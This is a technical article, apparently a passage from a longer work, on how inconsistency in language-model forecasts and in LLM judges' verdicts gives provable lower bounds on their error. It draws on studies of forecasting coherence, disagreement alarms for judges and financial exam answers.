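The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually report the average over many forecasts. Forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

*Logarithmic loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a forecast of 60%, it is 0.51 if the event occurs and 0.92 if it doesn't. The loss is larger for more confident mistakes, and it is infinite if an event occurs that the forecaster gave a probability of zero.

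Both are *proper* scores, which means that forecasters expect the lowest loss when they report the probability they believe. In an example from *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007), a forecaster who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying 60% and 0.2425 from saying 65%. Scoring by absolute error would reward exaggeration, because saying 65% would lower the expected loss from 0.48 to 0.47.

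### The loss that incoherence proves

A set of forecasts is *coherent* if a single assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes could produce all of them. Forecasts of 60% for an event and 60% for its negation are incoherent. The nearest coherent pair is 50% and 50%, which differs from the original pair by 0.1 in each forecast, so the squared distance between the two pairs is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

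Whether or not the event occurs, the total squared error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 for the original pair and 0.50 for the coherent pair. The tester therefore knows in advance that the original forecasts' total error will be 0.02 higher than it had to be.

The same holds for any incoherent forecasts. Moving them to the nearest coherent ones lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome, by at least the squared distance. Predd and colleagues credit the statistician Bruno de Finetti with the first work on the subject, which used squared error and dates from 1974. They prove that under any continuous proper score, some coherent set of forecasts does better than an incoherent set in every outcome. No set of forecasts does better than a coherent one in every outcome.

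For squared error the proof is a piece of geometry. We treat a list of n forecasts as a point in n dimensions. Each possible outcome is also a point, whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the total squared error is the squared distance from the forecasts to the outcome that occurs. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible outcomes, so they form a solid shape with no dents. Let f be the incoherent forecasts, g the nearest coherent ones and v the outcome. The straight line from g to v stays inside the shape, and no point on it is closer to f than g is. So the angle at g is at least a right angle, and by Pythagoras's theorem

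|f − v|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|².

The left side is the loss of the original forecasts, and the last term is the loss of the coherent ones.

An example from Predd and colleagues shows that the improvement can exceed the squared distance. A forecaster gives 95% to one event and 55% to a second event that must occur whenever the first does. The nearest coherent forecasts are 75% for both events, a squared distance of 0.08 away.

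| What happens | Loss of 95% and 55% | Loss of 75% and 75% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Only the second | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The squared distance serves the same purpose as the repair distance did for yes/no answers. It is the largest excess loss that anyone can prove from the forecasts alone, because the nearest coherent forecasts might be the true probabilities. If they are, the average loss of the original forecasts exceeds that of the best possible forecasts by exactly the squared distance.

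The proven loss can be much smaller than the actual loss. With forecasts of 60% for an event and 60% for its negation, the proven loss is 0.02 and the actual loss is 0.52. How much of the remaining 0.50 is avoidable depends on the event's true probability, which the two forecasts don't show. For a fair coin toss, even a perfect forecaster loses 0.50, so only the 0.02 is avoidable. If the true probability is 95%, a perfect forecaster loses 0.095 on average, so the avoidable loss is 0.425, and the incoherence proves less than a twentieth of it.

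The lower bound on loss for a negation pair is at most 0.5, which it reaches when a forecaster gives 100% to both the event and its negation. A forecaster who gives 100% to an event that doesn't happen and 0% to its negation has a loss of 2, four times that maximum, but the lower bound is zero because the two forecasts are consistent.

### The same bound as a betting profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures incoherence by the profit that a trader could make from it. It treats each forecast as a market price that a trader can move. The market pays the trader the change in the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A trader who moves a forecast from 60% to 50% therefore loses 0.18 if the event occurs and gains 0.22 if it doesn't.

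If a model gives 60% to both an event and its negation, the trader moves both prices to 50%. Exactly one of the two statements must turn out true, so the trader loses 0.18 on that one and gains 0.22 on the other, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.041.

These payments are differences in logarithmic loss. The largest profit that a trader can guarantee is therefore also the largest reduction in logarithmic loss that is certain whatever happens. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes the measure in this way, as an improvement that someone correcting the forecasts could guarantee in the worst case. For a forecast p for an event and q for its negation, the profit is

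−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The trader reaches it by converting p and 1 − q into log-odds, the logarithms of p/(1 − p) and (1 − q)/q, and averaging them. With p and q both 60%, the formula gives 0.041. The actual logarithmic loss of the pair is 0.51 + 0.92 = 1.43, about 35 times as much.

The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, and forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so both pairs miss 100% by ten points. Each pair has a proven squared loss of 0.005. But the proven logarithmic loss is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because the logarithmic score penalizes small errors heavily when a forecast is near 0%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, roughly that of the first pair.

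### Violation rates from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini

The first measurements of this kind, by Fluri and colleagues in 2023, covered GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The models gave probabilities for 175 events and their negations, and for 104 events that each had several wordings. They also predicted quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record in each of five future years. The last check used Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of A times that of B given A to equal the probability of B times that of A given B.

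Fluri and colleagues scored the size of each violation between 0 and 1 and counted those above 0.2. They also tried prompting the models to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Successive years | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
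| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

For negation, a violation above 0.2 proves that at least one of the two forecasts is more than ten percentage points from the true probability, by the same argument as for two chess evaluations that should match. The rows aren't comparable with each other. For Bayes' rule, the size of a violation is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 is enough to reach 0.2, which helps explain the high rates.

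The prompt reduced the violations it was aimed at but not the others. Violations of Bayes' rule rose by only five cases out of 51, which could be chance. Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times and found that randomness in the models' answers accounted for less than a fifth of the paraphrase violations.

Paleka and colleagues extended the method to ten checks. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All concerned events from mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, and had known outcomes by the time of the study. GPT-4o combined the questions into linked groups, and the forecasters answered each question separately. Most forecasters answered 500 groups per check.

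An automatic filter discarded groups whose questions did not have the intended relation. This relation is easy to get wrong. For example, one printed question asks whether Russia will land people on the Moon, and it resolves to "no" if the facts are unclear at the deadline. If the negated question had the same clause, both could resolve to "no", and forecasts that added up to less than 100% would be legitimate.

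The next table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed each check. The last two columns give the correlation across all forecasters between average violation size and Brier score.

| Check | Rule | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation, market | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
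| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P are equally likely | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
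| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of P given Q and P given not-Q | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

o1-mini failed more than half the negation checks, but these failures prove only a small minimum loss. The average guaranteed profit on a question and its negation was 0.07 for market questions and 0.08 for news questions. By comparison, a forecaster who always says 50% has a logarithmic loss of 1.39 on every such pair.

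### Why a correlation is not a bound

The correlation of 0.92 describes how a particular group of forecasters compare with each other, so it isn't enough to show that a tester can replace the Brier score with the conditional check. The lower bound doesn't depend on that correlation and applies to each forecaster separately, including ones unlike any in the study.

Paleka and colleagues also built only 15 forecasters from eight models, with and without written reasoning, and left out those that did worse than chance. With so few forecasters, a correlation can change a lot from one set of questions to another, as it does for negation. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so almost any measure of general ability will correlate with accuracy. Error rates on a standard test of academic knowledge correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for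 news questions. The correlations for the ten checks combined were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49.

The trend can fail, as it does for a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues point out that this forecaster passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It passes seven of the ten checks in all, failing only "But" and the two conditional checks, and its Brier score is 0.25. It fails a conditional check because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

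A slightly more careful forecaster passes all ten checks. It treats every basic question as a separate toss of a fair coin, so it gives 50% to P, 50% to Q given P, 25% to "P and Q" and 75% to "P or Q". These forecasts are coherent, but their Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25. Adding more checks would not reveal its errors, because no check can fail when all the forecasts come from a single assignment of probabilities.

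### Incoherence in current models

The largest recent comparison is *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges and their combinations make 14 events. For each of 100 cases, each model forecast all 14 events in separate conversations.

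Here the bettor pays fixed prices and can stake one unit in total. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the smallest that the largest single forecast error could be under any coherent set of true probabilities. For the forecasts of 60% and 60%, it is 0.1. In one of their examples, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two ranges and 81.67% to the two combined. The two separate forecasts add up to 3.34 points less than the combined one, so at least one of the three is off by at least 1.11 points.

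The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because nobody can predict daily stock returns well. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Incoherence therefore distinguishes these models sensitively, without waiting for outcomes. But a model with a hundred times the incoherence of another may have a Brier score at most 10% higher, so we can infer little about the size of the loss from the size of the incoherence.

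The choice of questions affects the guaranteed profit too. Adding events to the set never lowers it, and adding questions about two stocks together raised it for GPT-OSS-120B. It also rose when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed but chose ones connected by an extra rule.

How the questions are asked can matter even more. When GPT-OSS-120B forecast all 14 events in one conversation, its incoherence almost disappeared. Adding a note saying "my gut says the probability is around 70%" to each separate question increased incoherence sharply, presumably because the note pulled the forecasts for an event and its negation towards the same number. Repeating the questions made little difference, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

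Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008. These forecasts can't be given a Brier score until those days have passed, but their inconsistency already shows that they contain some error.

Forecasters that can search the web are also incoherent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, with access to news, on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. They gave equal weight to prediction-market questions and questions about published data when averaging the results. The squared difference between 100% and the sum of the forecasts for an event and its negation averaged 0.047. Moving to the nearest coherent pair splits each difference equally between the two forecasts, so the average squared error per forecast must be at least a quarter of this,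 about 0.012. The Brier score on the original questions was 0.152, nearly 13 times as high, though an unknown part of that loss was unavoidable.

### Correcting the forecasts

Incoherence proves that better forecasts exist, so Paleka and colleagues tried to compute them and use them instead, with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the program writes a linked question, such as the negation, asks the model to forecast both, and replaces the first forecast with the one that a profit-seeking trader would set. It can then repeat the process on its own corrected forecasts.

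A single correction doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting the first forecast against the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second against the third gives about 65%, so the two corrected forecasts still differ. More rounds bring them closer. However, using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question for one round and cost an estimated $2,500 per question for four rounds, so Paleka and colleagues tested only a few checks, using GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

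| Corrected for | Failures on those checks | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the program corrected for, but not reliably on others. Correcting for negation reduced negation failures from 43% to 9%, but failures of the "And" check rose from 20% to 65% and accuracy fell. The Brier score improved in two cases and worsened in two, so fewer failures on a corrected check did not reliably indicate better accuracy.

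This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total loss across the linked questions, because the Brier scores here cover only the original questions. If the model's forecast for the original question was better than its forecast for the negation, combining them improves the forecast for the negation but worsens the one for the original question.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts cannot both be right, because winning by at least five implies winning by at least one. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast wrong but improves the second by more, so the total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

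The guarantee also doesn't cover the number of correct answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that moving a model's probabilities for 412 statements to coherent values raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on paraphrase pairs. Suppose a model gives 55% and 10% to two wordings of a true statement. Replacing both with their average, 32.5%, lowers the total squared error but leaves both forecasts on the wrong side of 50%.

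Training on actual outcomes can have uneven effects too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on forecasting questions, then ran the ten checks on events up to 2028. Violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "And" check, but rose by 46% on negation.

Yuan and colleagues had more success by letting a second model read the reasoning behind each forecast. They trained this model to reduce incoherence and the Brier score and to stay close to the original forecasts. The next table compares this method with other ways of correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts.

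| Method | Brier score | Violations of rules about sums | Violations of rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained second model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Second model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The second model's advantage seems to come mostly from the reasoning, because without it the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The two methods that removed every violation were the least accurate of the four. Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts reduced the original Brier score by only about 3%, and the untrained second model produced consistent forecasts that were worse than the inconsistent ones it started with.

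## Judges that disagree about the same answers

Linked answers can also come from different models. Researchers with too many chatbot answers to grade by hand often use other language models as judges. Two judges' verdicts on the same answer must match, so if one passes it and the other fails it, one of them is wrong. Testing this relation doesn't require writing a second question, whose wording might change the meaning.

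Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004) showed that the disagreement between two independently trained models gives a lower bound on prediction error. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement between judges to build an alarm that goes off when no possible answer key would let every judge reach a required accuracy. A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), describes the method in more detail.

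### Two judges and 25 answers

Suppose two judges each mark 25 answers as pass or fail, and they disagree on 8. In each of those 8 cases, one of them is wrong, so together they made at least 8 errors in 50 verdicts, or 16%. The less accurate judge made at least 4 errors, and so was right about at most 21 of the 25 answers, or 84%.

More generally, the v/2 bound for separate pairs limits how often two accurate judges can disagree. If both are at least x accurate, the share of items on which they disagree, d, satisfies

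d ≤ 2(1 − x).

For example, two judges who are each at least 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of the items. So if two judges disagree on more than 20%, at least one of them is less than 90% accurate.

In *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, Jiang and Baek (2022) trained the same network twice from different random seeds, and the two versions disagreed about as often as each was wrong. At least one version must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their disagreement gave a lower bound of about half their actual error rate. There is no reason to expect the same relationship between disagreement and error in judges that different companies have trained in different ways.

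### Accuracy on each label

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be bad at the rarer verdict. If only 4 of 25 answers deserve to fail, a judge that passes everything is 84% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore requires each judge to reach the threshold on each label separately, which here means the answers that deserve to pass and those that deserve to fail.

Suppose the first judge failed 4 of the 25 answers, and the second failed those 4 plus 8 others. The tester doesn't know how many answers deserve to fail, but can work out the highest accuracy each judge could have for any given number.

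| Answers that deserve to fail | First judge, overall | Second judge, overall | First judge, answers that deserve to fail | Second judge, answers that deserve to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 62% |
| 5 | 96% | 72% | 80% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| 7 | 88% | 80% | 57% | 72% |
| 8 | 84% | 84% | 50% | 76% |
| 12 | 68% | 100% | 33% | 100% |

If the tester requires 75% overall, the alarm stays silent, because both judges could meet the requirement if six, seven or eight answers deserve to fail. The alarm sounds if the tester requires 75% on each label, because at least one of the last two columns is below 75% for every possible number of answers that deserve to fail, including the numbers not shown.

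The highest accuracy threshold that both judges could meet on each label is 67%, which a short calculation approximates. Suppose both judges are at least x accurate on each label. The first judge failed only 4 answers, so at most 4/x answers can deserve to fail. The second passed only 13, so at most 13/x can deserve to pass. These two limits must add up to at least 25, the total number of answers, so 17/x is at least 25 and x is at most 68%.

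For any number of labels, the tester takes the lowest count that any judge has for each label, adds these counts and divides by the number of items. The threshold cannot be higher than the result. The true limit may be slightly lower, as it is here, because items come in whole numbers.

### Searching for a possible answer key

A computer can do the same search with any number of judges and labels. Let K(t) be the unknown number of items whose correct label is t, which is the same for every judge because they all graded the same items. For each judge, let n(r, t) be the unknown number of items that the judge labelled r when the correct label was t, and let G(r) be the total number of items the judge labelled r, which the tester can count. None of these numbers can be negative, and they must satisfy four conditions.

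1. The values of K(t) add up to the number of items.
2. For each judge and each correct label t, the values of n(r, t) add up to K(t), because the judge gave every item exactly one label.
3. For each judge and each label r, the values of n(r, t) add up to G(r), because every item has exactly one correct label.
4. For each judge and each label t, n(t, t) is at least x times K(t). This is the required accuracy.

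Once the tester has chosen x, every condition is linear, so linear programming can either find numbers that satisfy them all or prove that none exist. If none exist, the alarm sounds, because at least one judge falls short on at least one label whatever the answer key is. Corrada-Emmanuel checks every possible set of key counts in turn (351 for 25 items and three labels). A program that allows fractions instead of whole numbers may miss an alarm, but it can't raise a false one.

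In an example from the companion paper, a judge labels ten items, four as "a" and six as "b". If the key contains seven "a" items, the conditions rule out the judge being right about three of its "a" labels and one of its "b" labels. If only one "b" label was right, the other five went to items that are really "a", which leaves only two "a" items that the judge could have labelled correctly. Before the tester sees any labels, 286 combinations of key counts and correct answers are possible for ten items. Knowing that the judge gave four "a" labels and six "b" labels reduces these to 35.

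These conditions use only each judge's totals, so they can miss disagreements on individual items. Suppose two judges label the same 20 items and disagree on every one, but each uses "a" ten times and "tie" ten times. Their totals are identical, so the conditions can't rule out that both judges are perfect. Corrada-Emmanuel also gives equations for how often each pair of labels occurs on the same item, which would catch this case.

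### Three models grading arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test of the alarm because the correct answers are not in dispute. In an earlier paper, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) had three models grade 281 answers that Google's PaLM 2 had given to long sums with nested brackets. They required each grader to be more than 50% accurate on both the correct and the incorrect answers.

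Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 54 were actually incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as correct, so it could meet the requirement only if fewer than 94 were actually correct. With 281 answers, the two conditions can't both hold, which triggered the alarm. Requiring only 50% accuracy overall would not have triggered it, because both models could have been nearly 63% accurate despite disagreeing on 209 answers.

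In fact, 237 of the answers were incorrect and 44 were correct. Mistral Large recognised 26 (11%) of the incorrect answers as incorrect, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 21 (48%) of the correct ones, so both failed the requirement. The paper lists the graders' verdicts by true label, so we can compare the proven and actual error for each pair.

| Pair of graders | Answers they disagreed on | Answers both got wrong | Proven error rate | Actual error rate |
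|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo | 114 | 23 | 20% | 28% |
| Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo | 209 | 26 | 37% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku and Mistral Large | 149 | 87 | 27% | 57% |

The gap is smallest for the two pairs that include GPT-4 Turbo, which tended to reject answers, while the other judges often accepted wrong ones. Claude Haiku and Mistral Large both accepted 87 of the wrong answers, so their disagreements prove fewer than half of their errors. That pair also didn't set off the alarm, although Mistral Large missed almost nine in ten of the wrong answers. A tester therefore benefits from choosing judges likely to make different mistakes.

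### Twenty-five comparisons from MT-Bench

Corrada-Emmanuel's two 2025 papers demonstrate the alarm on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' answers to the same prompt. A judge can prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie, so there are three labels. The benchmark includes about 5,000 human judgments, but only 269 comparisons had votes from at least two people. Of these, 25 also had grades from both GPT-4 and the researchers who built the benchmark. These two were the judges, and the human vote was the answer key used to check the result afterwards.

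The researchers preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. The companion paper reports that the alarm sounds for any required accuracy above 46% on every label, and the shorter paper reports that it sounds at 50%.

The printed counts don't support either figure. The lowest counts for the three labels are 4, 10 and 3, which add up to 17, and 17 divided by 25 is 68%. There is also an answer key under which both graders reach two thirds on every label:

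| Correct grade | Comparisons | Researchers right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 6 | 5 (83%) | 4 (67%) |
| Second answer better | 15 | 10 (67%) | 15 (100%) |
| Tie | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) |

This key also fits the published counts of how often each pair of grades occurred together. The alarm should therefore sound only if the tester requires more than two thirds. (The companion paper's list of individual grades gives GPT-4 one more vote for the first answer and one fewer tie, but the threshold from the totals stays the same.)

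The graders' accuracy, measured against the human vote, did fall below 50% on some labels. The researchers correctly judged 25% of the comparisons in which the first answer was better, and GPT-4 correctly judged 14% of the ties. Without an answer key, though, the tester could conclude from the grades only that at least one grader was no more than two thirds accurate on at least one label.

Such a small sample also provides little evidence about GPT-4 as a judge. The 14% is one tie out of seven, and the 25% is one comparison out of four. Corrada-Emmanuel calls it a toy example, meant to illustrate the logic and not to show that the alarm is useful in practice.

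The gap between proven and actual error is large here too. The graders disagreed on 9 comparisons, which proves 9 errors in 50 grades, or 18%. Measured against the human vote, they made 21 errors, or 42%. The companion paper's list includes five comparisons where the two graders agreed with each other but not with the human vote.

### What the alarm leaves open

Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the alarm, like other consistency checks, can't detect errors the judges agree on. Judges can also agree by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, warns that exact-match agreement, the usual measure, doesn't correct for this. Two judges who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time.

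This matters when researchers use agreement to select a judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges that run on local hardware with two commercial ones, on feedback for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two of the local judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. The paper uses this agreement only to choose candidates for expert review, because the judges could share a bias and no expert had yet graded the feedback.

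The alarm also doesn't show which judge is at fault or why. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke detector, which doesn't show what is burning. In the arithmetic test, Mistral Large must have failed if most of the answers were incorrect, and GPT-4 Turbo must have failed if most were correct. A tester who knew from another source that at least 54 of the 281 answers were incorrect could conclude that Mistral Large had failed, but not that GPT-4 Turbo had passed.

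### When there may be no single correct verdict

Disagreement between judges proves that one of them is wrong only if each item has exactly one correct label. This holds for arithmetic but may not hold for preferences, because two people can prefer different answers without either being mistaken. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that, excluding ties, human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time and with GPT-4 85% of the time. If every comparison had one correct winner, the 19% disagreement between the experts would prove that their average error rate was at least 9.5%.

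In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) give the example of raters who reasonably disagree about whether an answer's length makes it more or less helpful. They suggest asking raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable, instead of only one. This can change which judge looks best. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model that standard validation selected performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable verdicts.

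People can also disagree about comparisons that models disagree about. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people rated 23 pairs of responses, including 21 chosen because models disagreed about them. Agreement between the raters ranged from 40% on one pair to 100% on others. Because of this selection, the figures don't show how common such disagreements are.

Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that a test may have no valid answer key. In that case, the alarm shows only that no key would let all the judges meet the requirement. He suggests using the calculation in reverse, on the experts whose votes determine a key. Researchers would then report the highest accuracy that all the experts could have reached on every label, assuming a correct key exists.

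The assumption has a large effect on the count of provable errors in the 25 MT-Bench comparisons. In seven of the nine disagreements, one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner, and both verdicts could be reasonable if one answer was only slightly better. The human vote doesn't settle these cases independently, because Corrada-Emmanuel counted one vote for an answer and one for a tie as a preference for that answer. If we accept both verdicts in those seven comparisons, the count falls from nine to two.

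## Financial exam questions answered consistently and wrongly

Exam questions come with an answer key, so a researcher can count consistency violations and errors in the same set of answers. In 2026, Xiang Zhang, Lovedeep Gondara and Jekaterina Novikova of the investment company Vanguard did this for financial questions in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. Legal restrictions often prevent financial firms from sharing correct answers, and many rely on agreement between a model's answers instead.

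Zhang and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from each of four datasets. Two contain questions from the first and second levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, and a third covers the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. These three are multiple choice. In the fourth, FinQA, the model has to calculate a number from financial tables.

A language model then wrote up to ten kinds of variant for each question, three of each kind. Some reorder or relabel the options, reword the question or the wrong options, or translate the question into another language. Others add true background facts or irrelevant text, swap interchangeable conditions, or negate the question. The tenth kind repeats the question with different instructions for reasoning. A second model checked the variants and accepted 98.8% of them.

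GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions. Each observation covers one question and one kind of variation, so it contains the answer to the original question (the *baseline answer*) and the answers to the three variants. With different models writing and checking the variants, there were 23,170 observations. Zhang and colleagues compared each baseline answer with the answer key and scored the agreement among the four answers from 0 to 1. They called an observation consistent if it scored at least 0.8.

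| | Baseline answer right | Baseline answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 |
| Total | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 |

The baseline answer was wrong in 2,014 observations (8.7%). In 1,213 of these (60%), the four answers were consistent, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

Consistency still helps predict correctness, since the baseline answer was wrong in 5.8% of the consistent observations and 33.7% of the inconsistent ones. Discarding the inconsistent observations would cut the error rate by a third, but most of the errors would remain.

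### How much the violations prove

The share of inconsistent observations, 10.3%, is higher than the baseline error rate because many of the errors are in the answers to the variants. The baseline answer was right in 1,577 of the 2,378 inconsistent observations, so at least one of the three variant answers was wrong in each.

A fair comparison has to cover all four answers. Each inconsistent observation proves at least one error among four answers, so the violations prove at least 2,378 errors among 92,680 answers, or 2.6%. They prove no errors among the baseline answers, because the wrong answer in each case could be one of the other three.

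We can also work out roughly how many of the 92,680 answers were actually wrong. If all four answers are wrong in every consistent observation with a wrong baseline, those observations contain 4,852 errors. Each inconsistent observation contains at least one error, and at most three if the baseline answer was right or four if it was wrong. The total is therefore between 7.8% and 13.8%, or three to five times what the violations prove by this count. (A two–two split proves two errors instead of one, so the repair distance may be somewhat larger than 2,378.)

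The 2.6% figure depends on the assumption that no two observations share an answer. If the researchers reused one baseline answer for all ten kinds of variation, the violations would prove less.

The gap also depends on the type of question:

| Dataset | Wrong baseline answers | Of these, consistent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
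| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

FinQA has the highest share, which is surprising because a wrong calculation can produce any number, while a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers. The high share may be partly because a model misreads the same table in the same way each time. Some of these answers may also be right but differ from the key in rounding or units.

### The 0.8 threshold

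For multiple-choice questions, the consistency score is

1 − H/log n,

where n is the number of answers and H is their *entropy*, which measures how evenly they are spread over the options. Four answers can split in only five ways. The score is 1 if all four match, 0.59 if three match, 0.5 for a two–two split, 0.25 if two match and the others differ, and 0 if all four differ. Any threshold above 0.59 therefore requires all four answers to match.

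Zhang and colleagues found that the share of observations that are consistent but wrong hardly changes once the threshold reaches 0.6, and they take this as evidence that few of these errors are borderline cases. But for multiple-choice questions, the share can't change between thresholds of 0.6 and 1, because no score falls between them. The slight drop from 5.24% at a threshold of 0.8 to 5.05% at 1 must therefore come from FinQA.

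Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the share to 7.2% of all observations, or about 83% of the errors. But the added observations contain answers that contradict each other, so a tester would have noticed them. The 0.8 threshold is therefore better for a lower bound.

The second conclusion is that 77.7% of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) show "complete answer collapse", meaning that the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. The three multiple-choice datasets also contribute exactly 942 consistent errors (248 + 317 + 377). A consistent error on a multiple-choice question has to be the same in all four answers, so most likely all of these counted as identical and none from FinQA did, perhaps because the models wrote the same number in different ways. The 77.7% would then reflect the mix of datasets rather than how persistent the errors are. In 942 observations, the model still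 chose the same wrong option all four times.

The negated variants raise a separate problem because their correct answers differ from the original question's. The paper compares answers in a "canonical frame", presumably by translating an answer to a negated question back into an answer to the original, but it doesn't explain how. Without a valid translation, a model that handled the negation correctly would look inconsistent, and the violation wouldn't be evidence of an error. Oddly, consistent errors make up 6.26% of GPT-5.5's observations with negation but only 0.24% of Claude's, although the two models are much closer on the other kinds of variation.

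Fortunately, only 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors involve negation. Leaving out all the negated variants could not bring the 60% below 59.4%.

### Repeated errors in other tests

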